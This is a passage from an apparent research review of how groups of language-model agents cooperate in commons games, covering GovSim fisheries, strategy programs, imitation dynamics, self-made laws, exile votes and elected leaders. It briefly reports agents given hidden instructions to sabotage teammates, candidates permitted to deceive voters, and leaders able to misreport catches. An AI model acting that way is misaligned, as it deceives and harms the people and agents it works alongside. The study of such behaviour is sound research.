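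Starting with a generous group does not always help either. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that smaller models often survived longer when prompted to be selfish. Agents with altruistic prompts sometimes harvested too little and starved.

### What lets a group absorb a bad member

In Hu and colleagues' games, showing everyone's individual contributions slowed the decline about as much as adding one unconditional contributor. But a group can identify a bad member and still fail to limit the damage. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied teams of four GPT-5.4-mini agents that made soup together in a simulated kitchen. One agent had hidden instructions to disrupt the work, and its teammates could not change its behaviour. They nearly always identified it eventually. Recovery was most evident when the bad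 agent broke its promises, which teammates could easily describe and trace to it. Recovery was much less certain when the agent slowed everyone down by leaving ingredients in inconvenient places. A prompt that pressed agents to identify whoever was causing trouble helped with this harder case, but it reduced the output of teams without a bad agent by 37.5%.

Communication helps if the bad member can respond to it and everyone can see it. In Seyedin and colleagues' single-model groups, cooperation averaged 59% without communication, 92% with public messages and 70% with private messages only. Gemini cooperated less with private messages than with none. However, the figures for individual models are unreliable, because Gemini's rate without communication was 96% in one experiment and 55.5% in another with the same rules.

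If a member will not listen, the group needs some way to exclude it. The standard GovSim fishery doesn't provide one, so the others can only fish less to compensate or fish more in retaliation, which hurts them too. The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* could pass laws to exile a member, but they voted down exile laws that would have saved the group.

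Spare stock gives the other measures time to work. If four agents take c tons each from a full lake, a fifth can take 50 − 4c tons without reducing next month's stock. That is 10 tons if the others take 10 each, but 26 if they take 6, as GPT-4o's agents usually do. Their caution may have helped the fishery survive the newcomer, but it also leaves more for a free-rider to take. Selfish behaviour can then spread if agents copy whoever earns the most. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites simulations in which such copying drove larger groups towards selfish outcomes.

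## Groups of up to 256 agents

Most of the groups described so far had between three and ten members, partly because each move by each agent requires a new model query. A 20-round game with 256 agents would take 5,120 queries for the moves alone. Willis and colleagues had a model write each agent as a program beforehand, so hundreds of agents can play the same game many times without any queries during play.

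### From an instruction to a program

The model receives the rules of a game and a request to design a strategy with a certain attitude. For collective strategies, the request uses the word "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". For selfish ones, it uses "individualistic", "opportunistic", "self-interested" or "selfish". The model describes its strategy in ordinary language, then writes it as Python code that reads the history of the game and returns either cooperate or defect.

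The agents are anonymous and cannot communicate. After each round, an agent learns how many of its opponents cooperated but not which ones. It can retaliate only by defecting, which hurts the whole group. The method comes from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which used the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where retaliation always falls on the player that provoked it.

The paper's first version, from February 2026, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and three open models, and used a prompt for "exploitative" strategies instead of selfish ones. The revised version, from May 2026, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all small and fairly cheap models. The results below come from the revised version unless the text mentions February.

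### Three games with two moves

Every game lasts 20 rounds, and the agents know this. With n players, the rules for each round are:

- **Public goods game:** Each contribution of 1 unit doubles, and the program divides the total equally among all players. Players who defect keep their unit. Everyone gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **Collective-risk game:** If at least half of the players contribute, everyone receives 2 units. Defectors keep 1 unit whether or not the group succeeds.
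- **Resource game:** A player who holds back takes 1/(2n) of the current stock, and a defector takes 1/n. The stock starts at its capacity of 4n units, so restraint by everyone brings each player 2 units a round. If everyone defects, each gets 4 units once and the stock is gone for good.

Willis and colleagues report welfare efficiency, a group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%). In the public goods game, this equals the share of moves that are contributions, because each contribution adds 1 unit to the group's total.

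The measure is harder to interpret in the collective-risk game. The game's worst outcome is a group that just misses the threshold, because its contributors gain nothing from what they gave. Universal defection is less bad, so a 64-player group in which everybody defects still scores about 24%.

### How much restraint the resource needs

Let s be the stock as a share of capacity and c the share of players who hold back. Those players take cs/2 between them and the defectors take (1 − c)s, which leaves cs/2. A remaining stock x then grows to x + 2x(1 − x), so the stock at the start of the next round is

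s′ = (cs/2)(3 − cs)

If the same share of players holds back every round, the stock settles where s′ = s. Solving for s gives

s = (3c − 2)/c²

This is above zero only if c is greater than 2/3. When the stock is very small, each round multiplies it by about 3c/2, so with less restraint than that it keeps shrinking towards nothing. The table also shows the group's long-run harvest, as a share of what it would get if everyone held back:

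| Players who hold back | Long-run stock | Long-run harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86% | 95% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 75% | 44% | 56% |
| 70% | 20% | 27% |
| Two thirds or less | 0% | 0% |

A group loses little when one agent in ten defects, but it loses most of its remaining harvest when the share of agents showing restraint falls from 80% to 70%. The game doesn't let the others make up for a defector by taking even less. In GovSim, the other agents could fish less for a while to compensate for a greedy newcomer.

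### What the programs do

Willis and colleagues compared the strategies by running them against every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. Collective strategies cooperated more than selfish ones in nearly every case. In the public goods game, the gap was smallest for Gemini, whose selfish strategies cooperated the most of the three models', often cooperating in the first round, and whose collective strategies cooperated the least. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always defected in the last round.

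Claude's strategies in the resource game were an exception in that the selfish ones cooperated more than the collective ones in later rounds. This was probably because the selfish strategies had taken more at the start and the depleted stock needed time to recover. Oddly, in this game the word "collective" led all three models to produce strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those produced with "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

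The paper prints the most typical program for each model and attitude in the public goods game:

| Program | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, collective | Contributes | Contributes if at least half of its opponents did, and otherwise with a probability of 25% to 70% |
| Gemini, collective | Contributes | Stops if too few opponents contributed, then has a 50% chance of resuming each round |
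| GPT, collective | Contributes | Contributes if at least half of the group did in the previous round |
| Claude, selfish | Defects | Defects again, then sometimes contributes if at least two opponents did |
| Gemini, selfish | Defects | Sometimes starts contributing if at least half of the group did |
| GPT, selfish | Defects | Contributes only after two rounds in which at least half of its opponents did |

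All three selfish programs can cooperate, but each contributes only after others do, so a group of copies of any one of them would never contribute. In a group of copies of GPT's collective program, if contributions fall below half even once, every copy stops contributing and none has a rule for starting again. Gemini's program can recover because it sometimes resumes contributing without waiting for the others.

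### Welfare as the selfish share grows

Willis and colleagues then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, each from a single model's strategies, with every possible mix of the two attitudes. Gemini's groups were the most robust to a growing share of selfish strategies, particularly in the public goods game. The researchers attribute this to the cooperative first moves of Gemini's selfish strategies. In the resource game, Gemini's groups of four did well even when every member was selfish.

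Gemini's collective strategies did well in resource groups of 4 but reached only about half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. The growth rule makes such a drop easy to produce, since the long-run harvest falls by 44% when a quarter of the players defect. Sampling may also contribute. If one collective strategy in ten tended to overharvest, about two thirds of the groups of 4 would contain none of them, while practically every group of 64 would contain several.

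In the February tests, all the models did worse in the resource game as groups grew. Only Claude's collective strategies reached the maximum at every size, and only in groups without exploitative members. GPT-5 Mini failed badly in collective-risk groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its strategies followed a turn-taking schedule and defected when the others did not keep to it. In one such schedule, even-numbered players contributed in even-numbered rounds. The prompt had ruled out these schedules because the players could not agree on one.

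The February paper concludes that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes for society when agents put their own gain first. The comparison is loose because the models came from six developers. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, also had the most robust groups in the public goods game, with good welfare even when every strategy was exploitative.

### When users copy what earns most

People who deploy agents may switch to whichever setup seems to do best. To model this, Willis and colleagues treat each agent as belonging to a user who has chosen a model and an attitude. The users' agents play in randomly formed groups, and users then compare their payoffs with those of others. A user i who looks at user j copies j's model and attitude with a probability that depends on their payoffs π:

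P(i copies j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))

The parameter β, the strength of imitation, controls how much payoffs affect whether a user copies another. At β = 0, the user copies half of the time whatever the payoffs. At a high β, the user almost certainly copies another whose payoff is even slightly higher. Earlier work, including *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), had applied cultural evolution to language models in two-player games. In that paper, every agent in a population ran on the same model, whereas here users can change models as well as instructions.

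The main results use β = 1. The table shows how welfare efficiency changes between groups of 4 and groups of 64 at that strength and at two others:

| Strength of imitation | Public goods game | Resource game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71% → 19% | 83% → 24% |
| 1 | 65% → 4% | 91% → 15% |
| 4 | 49% → 1% | 94% → 8% |

Larger groups did far worse at every strength of imitation. In the collective-risk game, efficiency fell from 67% to 26% with weak imitation and from 56% to 24% with strong imitation. The scores for groups of 64 are about what universal defection would earn, although they look like partial success.

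High welfare did not always require unselfish instructions. In resource groups of 4 with the strongest imitation, only 12% of users ended with a collective attitude, yet efficiency was 94%. Selfish Gemini strategies, which preserve the stock in small groups, had been chosen by 87% of users. Stronger imitation therefore slightly raised welfare in small resource groups, although it lowered welfare in the public goods game.

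In a variant where each agent played 16 games instead of 4 before users compared payoffs, the welfare figures were nearly the same. The variant also shows how far agents' behaviour can depart from their instructions. In public goods groups of 4, 40% of users had a collective attitude but 63% of all moves were contributions, so selfish strategies must have contributed at least 38% of the time. In groups of 64, 10% of users had a collective attitude but only 4% of moves were contributions. Most of the collective strategies' moves were therefore defections, as expected from programs that stop contributing when too few others contribute.

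The February version also found lower welfare in larger groups, although it used a different copying rule and mostly different models. Efficiency fell from 73% to 5% in the resource game. In the public goods game it fell only from 20% to 12%, because exploitative Claude strategies took over at both group sizes, so small groups did not protect the public good as they did in the revised version. In the revised version's groups of 64, selfish GPT-5.4 Mini strategies became the most common choice in the public goods and collective-risk games. The finding that larger groups lower welfare is therefore more robust than the finding about which model wins.

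### Why small groups protect cooperation

In the resource game, a defector in a small group noticeably damages its own future harvests. Suppose one player always defects while the others always hold back. In a group of 4, the stock falls so far that from the thirteenth round the defector earns less per round than it would have if everyone had held back. Because of its early gains, it still has 46 units after 20 rounds, compared with 40 under full restraint. In a group of 64, the stock hardly changes and the defector ends with 79 units. The temptation to defect is stronger in the larger group because each player bears a smaller part of the damage it causes. Scarcity is not the reason, since the stock in this game grows with the number of players.

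Small groups also differ more from one another, which can help restrained users even though they earn less than any defector in their own group. These are the totals after 20 rounds in groups of 4 if every player always makes the same move:

| Members who hold back | Each restrained member | Each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | – |
| 3 | 23 | 46 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | – | 4 |

If half of a large population always shows restraint and the program forms groups at random, restrained users average about 16 units and defectors about 13. Defectors earn twice as much as restrained users in every mixed group, but they are less often in groups whose resource survives. Users who copy high earners will therefore tend to copy restraint. Biologists call this process group selection.

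Nearly all groups of 64 drawn from the same population are close to half defectors. The resource lasts only if more than two thirds of a group's members show restraint, and only about one group in 250 would meet that condition. Because the groups all do about equally badly, defectors earn nearly twice as much as restrained users on average, so copying spreads defection.

Small groups can protect cooperation better when users' comparisons extend beyond their own group to a larger population. In the simulations from *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, copying within a single group of six favoured the lowest contributor, while copying across a larger population favoured equal contributions at moderate and high risk. A population of seven or eight agents was enough to produce this switch, though the result did not hold when imitation was weak. At a 90% risk of loss, groups reached their target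 in 47% of games under single-group selection, compared with 76% when the researchers picked a model at random.

Cooperation in the public goods game has to come from strategies that respond to one another, because differences between groups do not explain it. Each contribution lowers the giver's own payoff by 0.5 units in a group of 4 and by 0.97 in a group of 64, so at either size, players who always contribute earn less on average than players who never do. Suppose two of four players follow GPT's collective program and the others defect. Both keep contributing because half of the group does, but if one stopped, the other would stop too, so each directly influences what it receives next. In a group of 64 with 40 contributors, one more defector would not change anyone's next move.

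### Fixed programs and live agents

A program cannot reconsider its strategy, ask another player to hold back or propose a quota. It has only two possible moves, so it cannot make small adjustments. The models wrote their strategies at a low reasoning-effort setting, and more deliberation could have produced sturdier collective strategies or more effective selfish ones. The imitation model also assumes that users can see what others earn and can switch at no cost.

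Live agents have struggled in larger groups too, though partly for other reasons. Yuan and colleagues increased the number of agents in GovSim from 5 to 100, without discussion among the agents, but kept the resource at 100 units. The sustainable share therefore fell from 10 units per agent to half a unit. Agents can take only whole units, so a group of 100 could preserve a full resource only if half of its members took one unit each and the rest took nothing. With six of the seven prompting methods, groups of 50 nearly collapsed. The seventh method told agents to work out a division from their shared situation. With it, groups of up to 20 survived as long as groups of 5 in the fishery and the pasture. Groups of 50 still lasted more than half of the simulated year.

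Many of the failures came from agents ignoring each other in their arithmetic. In the first round of the pasture version, some agents calculated that the grass would regrow fully if half of it remained, then asked for the other half themselves. Two such agents are enough to strip the pasture, and a group of 100 is much more likely to contain two than a group of 5. Other agents tried to predict what everyone else would take. With 100 agents, one prediction method produced answers so long or disordered that the simulation could not use 48% of its decisions. These failures can happen without greed, and a strategy written as a program would avoid many of them because it would always divide correctly by the number of agents.

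Group size may not matter much over smaller ranges. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) found no credible effect of group size across several games after accounting for differences between them. It tested only a narrow range of sizes, so this result is compatible with a large drop between 4 and 64 players.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that size can change a group's behaviour even when its members have no conflict of interest. In their game, randomly paired agents earn points if they both choose the same word from two options. Larger populations were more likely to settle on one particular word, and above a certain size they always did. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In some cases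 the population settled on the word that individual agents had initially disfavoured, so testing a single agent would have predicted the wrong result.

Flint and colleagues also avoided querying a model for every move, but their method stays closer to live play. They recorded each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible memory of its last five encounters, then drew moves from those probabilities. The simulated results closely matched those of live agents. Recording every possible memory is feasible because two words and five encounters allow only about a thousand. A 20-round game among 64 players has far too many possible histories for this method, so directly checking the strategy programs would require live agents playing the same games.

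Agents that imitate their peers can still cooperate if they can also enforce restraint. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* reports that social learning and punishment together can lead agents running on different models to cooperate. Its live agents see how their peers are doing, can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and vote on a shared norm for harvesting. Voting takes only two model queries per agent each round, one to propose a norm and one to vote, so it is practical for larger groups than open discussion is.

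## Agents that write and vote on their own rules

Researchers supply most of the rules in these games. Agents can agree on a quota in conversation, but nothing enforces it, and where agents can fine one another, the researchers have set the price of a fine. In the long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied, the users usually made their own rules. A few recent studies give language-model agents some of that power.

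### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalls spending weeks on the case studies without finding any. The successful systems had different rules but shared more general features, which Ostrom called design principles and set out in *Governing the Commons*. The examples here are for an imaginary fishing village:

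| Principle | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Only forty named families may fish, and only inside the bay |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to costs | Families that help repair the harbour get more fishing days |
| 3. Collective choice, so that most users can take part in changing the rules | The families vote each spring on the length of the season |
| 4. Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them | A warden whom the families pay checks every boat's catch |
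| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a warning, a second a small fine and a third the loss of a season |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Two crews that claim the same spot take their dispute to a village meeting that evening |
| 7. Outside recognition of the users' right to organise | The national fisheries ministry lets the village's rules stand |
| 8. Nested layers of organisation for large systems | Each village runs its own bay, and a council of villages sets limits for fish that move between bays |

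The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom because the economics of crime recommends penalties that outweigh the gain from breaking a rule, but in many lasting systems the first penalty is far smaller than that. Ostrom suggests that even a small penalty shows the offender that others are watching and shows everyone else that rule-breakers get caught, so people who are willing to cooperate as long as others do can keep cooperating.

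The principles describe arrangements that lasted, but they don't explain how a group first gets organised. Rules are themselves a public good, since they also benefit people who didn't help make them. Ostrom calls this a second-level dilemma.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies and 77 cases. A case supported a principle if the principle was present and the community managed its resource well, or if it was absent and the community failed. Supporting cases outnumbered the others by at least two to one for every principle, and the association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all except nested layers. These are correlations in published cases, many of which lacked information on some of the principles, so they don't show that adopting a principle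 would rescue a failing commons. In a simulation, researchers can add or remove one rule at a time, which is hard to do in a real village.

### Laws written as programs

Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) lets agents make binding laws. In its simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents running on the same model share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round and must cover any shortfall from its savings. If it cannot, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

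Agents make laws after each harvest:

1. The agents discuss the situation, and each may propose one law as a short program in the Python language. A law can limit catches, penalise excess catches, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove a member.
2. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game. It rejects a law that creates resources from nothing or sets a catch limit too low to live on. The author then has two chances to repair it.
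3. The agents vote. They see a one-sentence summary, written by the same model, and a preview of the law's immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game".
4. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal or amend it.

Rehm tested three regimes that differ in how much fish the lake can hold. The remaining fish double each round, as in the original fishery. The five agents always need a total of 35 units a round.

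| Regime | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round |
|---|---|---|
| Enough fish for all | 100 | 50 |
| No slack | Falls from 100 to 65 | Falls to 32.5 |
| Too few fish | Falls from 100 to 56 | Falls to 28 |

In the second regime, the early surplus just covers the later shortage, so everyone can survive if the agents hold enough back at the start. In the third, the lake eventually feeds only four of the five agents, so the group needs resources from outside the lake to keep everyone alive.

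Rehm used eight models, two from each of the Claude 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Mistral families. Every model played five runs per condition, which makes 40 in all. The main measure is the share of runs that reached the twelfth round without anyone starving:

| Regime | Condition | No starvation | At least one agent left | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough fish | No laws | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.1 |
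| Enough fish | Self-made laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 4.0 |
| No slack | No laws | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.5 |
| No slack | Self-made laws | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| Too few fish | No laws | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.5 |
| Too few fish | Self-made laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.5 |

Agents removed by law don't count as starved, so a group that exiles four members and keeps one alive scores as well on the main measure as a group that keeps all five alive.

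### A gain under abundance only

When there were enough fish, self-made laws improved the outcome in 12 of the 40 matched pairs of runs and worsened it in 3. The p-value for this comparison alone is 0.035, but Rehm made six such comparisons. Correcting for multiple tests raises the p-value to 0.211, so the improvement could be due to chance.

Nearly half of the net gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Without laws, its groups always emptied the lake, after 2.6 rounds on average, while with laws they avoided starvation in four of five runs. Mistral Small 4's groups did worse with laws, falling from three successes to one. Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished without laws, yet on average more than three of the five members starved while the lake stayed healthy. Groups in this game can therefore fail without overfishing, and a catch limit would not have helped these agents.

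In the regime with too few fish, Rehm tried three changes to the law-making conditions:

| Change | No starvation | At least one agent left | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before proposals and decisions | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| Treasury stocked with 100 units | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.4 |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.5 |

Longer reasoning and a stocked treasury produced the same success rate, but groups succeeded in different ways. In all eleven successful runs with longer reasoning, the group removed members, whereas in ten of the eleven with a treasury, it kept all five agents alive by redistributing the stock. Once capacity reaches its floor, five agents are 7 units short each round, so a treasury of 100 units could cover the shortfall for the whole game. The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the units, and most groups did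 not do this well enough. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its treasury runs, while five of the eight models succeeded in none of theirs.

The groups with longer reasoning also lost more members than necessary. The lake alone could feed four agents, but in the runs where any agents remained at the end, these groups had an average of 2.2 left. Groups with a treasury had an average of 4.3.

### Why removal laws failed at the vote

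Agents often proposed the laws that would have reduced demand. Across the three regimes, without the extra changes, they made 2,171 valid proposals and enacted 531 of them. Catch limits passed 35% of the time and welfare payments 23%. Laws whose preview listed a member for removal made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed.

Part of this resistance may have been sensible. When there were too few fish, 91 of the 118 proposals that named members to remove would have removed two or more, although the lake's long-run yield fell short by only one member's ration. Only one of those 91 passed. Its description promised a fair lottery, but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game and removed four of the five, including its author. Three of the four agents it removed had voted for it, and the one it spared had voted against it. That run was the only one in that condition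 to finish without starvation.

To isolate the effect of the preview, Rehm took one law from a run and put several versions of it to a vote outside the game. The law removes any agent that cannot meet its needs when the stock is low. In one version, the threshold for "low" was above the current stock, so the law would remove an agent immediately, and the preview showed which one. In another, the threshold was 10 units, so the preview showed no immediate effects. Across eight models and about 470 votes per version, 8% of votes approved the immediate removal and 55% approved the deferred one.

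Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their written reasons, so voters had not simply overlooked it. When voters saw the complete program instead, they approved both versions less often, but still approved the deferred version more often (35%) than the immediate one (4%). Rehm also tested a harmless version of the law, which protects the same agent instead of removing it. Voters approved this about equally often whether it acted immediately (60%) or later (63%), so they did not prefer deferred laws in general.

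A follow-up separated the timing of the removal from the naming of the victim:

| Removal | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing affected approval more than naming the victim did. Naming the victim of a deferred law reduced approval by 39 percentage points if the victim was the voter, but by only 6 if it was someone else.

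The two versions differ, though, because a deferred law may never remove anyone, and a voter can reasonably prefer a law that acts only in an emergency. But a threshold of 10 units triggers removal too late. If one agent takes the 7 units it needs, the remaining 3 double to 6, which is less than it needs in the next round. The version that voters liked would therefore not keep even one agent alive unless it had savings. In the live games, all seven runs whose first removal came in the first three rounds finished without starvation, compared with one of the six whose first removal came in the seventh round or later. Healthier groups may simply have acted earlier, but the arithmetic gives some reason to believe that delay did harm.

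A sentence or two of framing could change the votes even more. Under severe scarcity, agents approved their own immediate removal in 34% of votes with the standard prompt. The rate rose to 91% when the prompt called sacrifice for the community a virtue, and fell to 2.5% when it told agents to put their own survival first. The prompt that praised sacrifice also promised a reward for it at the end of the game, so the 91% rate is a poor measure of altruism.

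*Internal vs. External* (2026) found a similar reluctance to penalise members in other games, including a public goods game. Groups that wrote their own constitutions tended to avoid sanctions, whereas the rules that an outside optimisation program evolved for them included peer punishment. One evolved rule required agents to spend a token punishing anyone who had contributed less than 10. One group's own rule required each member to contribute at least 1% of their wealth, with any shortfall deducted automatically, but the simulation had no mechanism for making the deduction. GovSim-SelfGovern avoids this problem because its program carries out whatever the agents enact.

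### Elected leaders

Groups can also let a leader set the rules. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Eight agents share the lake for up to six cycles. Four are candidates with assigned attitudes, ranging from altruistic and prosocial to individualistic and competitive. Before each harvest, the candidates publish agendas, the other four agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. The leader's agenda guides the harvest, but each agent can still take as much as it likes.

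Fish growth is also less predictable than in the original game. The remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle, so a catch that is safe on average can be too large when growth is low.

Across 640 runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer. They also lasted 35% longer than groups with a fixed leader. The detailed results for GPT-4o, with instructions to be truthful, make the advantage of elections look smaller:

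| Leadership | Group's total catch | Cycles survived | Runs lasting six cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected, average | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Fixed, average | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elected leaders on average. The average for all permanent leaders is low because it includes the individualistic and competitive ones. Elections therefore seem useful mainly for avoiding a bad leader when nobody knows in advance who is good. Voters managed this in groups with one candidate of each type, where the prosocial and altruistic candidates received most of the votes and competitive ones often received none.

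Losing candidates, however, stay in the group and keep fishing. When the candidates were mostly self-interested and the prompt allowed deception, GPT-4o groups with elections lasted only 1.8 cycles, about as long as groups without leaders. The competitive candidates averaged 24 units per cycle, nearly four times the sustainable share of 6.25. Voters in Faulkner and colleagues' study could reject a candidate's agenda but could not limit that candidate's catch.

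Groups with a leader also differ from leaderless groups in timing as well as leadership. They receive an agenda before their first harvest, whereas leaderless groups first talk after it. Since the leaderless groups collapsed within about two cycles, some of the benefit may come from hearing an early proposal for a sustainable catch. Researchers could measure how much by having the program give the same agenda to a group with no leader or election.

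### Norms without a known payoff

Unlike Faulkner's voters, who knew how the fish stock worked, the agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, by Prateek Gupta, Qiankun Zhong and colleagues, are not told how their actions will affect their payoffs. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, from 0 to 1, and its catch depends on that effort and on the stock. It also consumes a fixed amount each round. The agents have to learn from experience how much fishing is too much and how much is too little to live on.

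If R is the stock left after the harvest, K is the lake's capacity and r is the growth rate, the next stock is

R + rR(1 − R/K)

The lake grows fastest when it is half full, by rK/4 per round, where r is the growth rate and K is the lake's capacity. At the study's "harsh" growth rate of 0.2, the lake can sustain a catch of 5% of its capacity per round, and at the "rich" rate of 0.6 it can sustain 15%. The original GovSim lake can sustain 50%, so agents in this study have much less room for mistakes.

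After each harvest, agents can punish one another, learn from their peers' results and vote on a norm written in ordinary language. The winning norm appears in everyone's next prompt, but agents judge for themselves whether others have followed it. A run lasts up to 50 rounds and ends early if the stock collapses or any agent starves.

Gupta and colleagues ran ten trials per condition with seven models, starting the agents with altruistic norms, selfish norms or a mixture. In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1's groups often reached the 50-round limit and lasted significantly longer than any other model's. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30 rounds whatever norms they started with. The choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, and the starting norms accounted for only 2%. DeepSeek-R1's agents kept adjusting their norms as they learned, while GPT-4o's hardly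 changed theirs.

The researchers then removed social learning, the vote or both. Groups with neither lasted an average of 16.2 rounds, and groups with only social learning lasted 17.6. Groups with only the vote lasted 27.1 rounds, or 38.2 when they began with selfish norms. The average over all conditions was 21.0. Copying successful peers can spread overfishing, while a shared norm gives the group something else to follow. The vote did not help every model equally. With only the vote, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other models in this test.

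These results are less informative about punishment. Gupta and colleagues showed that cooperation collapses after punishment stops, but the players in that test were simple programs with fixed rules. The language-model agents could punish throughout, so we can't tell whether their norms needed enforcement.

### The eight principles in experiments with agents

The most direct evidence is for collective choice. In Gupta and colleagues' study, voting on a norm helped groups last longer, and in Rehm's, self-made laws may have helped groups when there were enough fish. Tewolde and colleagues' agents did much better in social dilemmas when they could vote on contracts, which the program then enforced. But none of these studies compares a rule that agents chose with the same rule imposed on them, so they can't show that taking part in the decision matters. In Rehm's harshest regime, groups in which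 one agent made the laws did slightly better than groups that voted, although the difference could be due to chance.

In most tests of monitoring, agents get information about each other's behavior for free. In GovSim, the mayor reads out everyone's catch, and in Hu and colleagues' games, contributions declined more slowly when individual contributions were shown. Ostrom's principle also requires monitors to be accountable to the resource's users. The leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' study come closest to meeting this requirement, because they see the true catches, can misreport them and can lose the next election. The study does not separate the effect of this accountability from the effect of having a leader.

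Sanctions have had mixed results, from contracts that worked well to punishments that slightly lowered Qwen 2.5 agents' contributions. Those sanctions had fixed rates and did not start with a warning, so the results do not show how well graduated sanctions would work. One of Rehm's prompts suggests that agents take such steps into account. Approval for removing another member fell by 28 points when the prompt required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposed law provided. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive reduced approval by only 10 points.

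Experiments usually fix the boundaries in advance, with a set number of agents and one lake. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer, but the existing agents had no power to refuse it entry. Rehm's agents can expel members, but nobody can apply to join. Agents in the fishery also cannot match benefits to costs, because they have no unequal work to reward, such as repairing a harbour or cleaning a canal. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to take everything left in a shared pool, which tests unequal power but not whether those who contribute more should receive more.

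The remaining three principles are almost untested. Agents can argue after a harvest, but no one has the job of settling their disputes. Rehm's groups without laws cannot make rules, which is relevant to the right to organise, but no outside authority overturns a law that a group has made. All of these groups manage a single resource on one level. Even Faulkner and colleagues' larger version, with 20 agents, is one group with one leader rather than several smaller groups with a common council.

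### Self-governance under someone else's procedure

In GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents write the laws, but Rehm decided who votes, how large a majority they need, what a law can change and what appears on the ballot. The preview on the ballot strongly affected which removals passed.

Ostrom and Edella Schlager's classification of property rights can be used to describe how much the agents control. It distinguishes the rights to enter a resource, harvest from it, manage its use, exclude others and sell any of these rights. Agents in the original GovSim have the first two, and can manage the lake only by persuasion. Rehm's agents can also make binding rules for its use, and have part of the right to exclude others. These rights are enough to count as governing their fishery. Schlager found that inshore fishers with only the first three rights could organise themselves, and the users of many lasting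 commons never had the right to sell.

People rarely invent their procedures from nothing either. A village may inherit its assembly and voting rule from earlier generations or from national law. But communities can usually change those higher-level rules too, though slowly, and Ostrom regarded this as part of how lasting institutions adapt. Rehm's agents cannot adopt a secret ballot, hand the decision to a committee or ask for a clearer preview, even if a majority vote keeps blocking the laws they need.

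They also avoid Ostrom's second-level dilemma. An agent gives up no fish to propose a law or vote on it, so it saves nothing by leaving that work to others. All five voters are also copies of one model, which may make agreement easier. A harder test would use a mixed group, charge agents for the time they spend on rule-making and let them amend the voting procedure itself.

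## A shared energy reserve

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested agents without any of the tools from the earlier experiments, such as discussion, punishment or votes. Four agents running on the same model each managed a household with spare electricity during the day and a shortage at night. The households shared an energy reserve that partly refilled each day. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had contributed or requested. Each run lasted 24 rounds.

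### One day and one night

Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, of which 3 kWh is flexible. It also has a battery of its own. In each round, its agent chooses four amounts:

- how much of the daytime surplus to store in the household's battery
- how much of it to contribute to the shared reserve
- how much flexible demand to switch off at night
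- how much energy to request from the reserve

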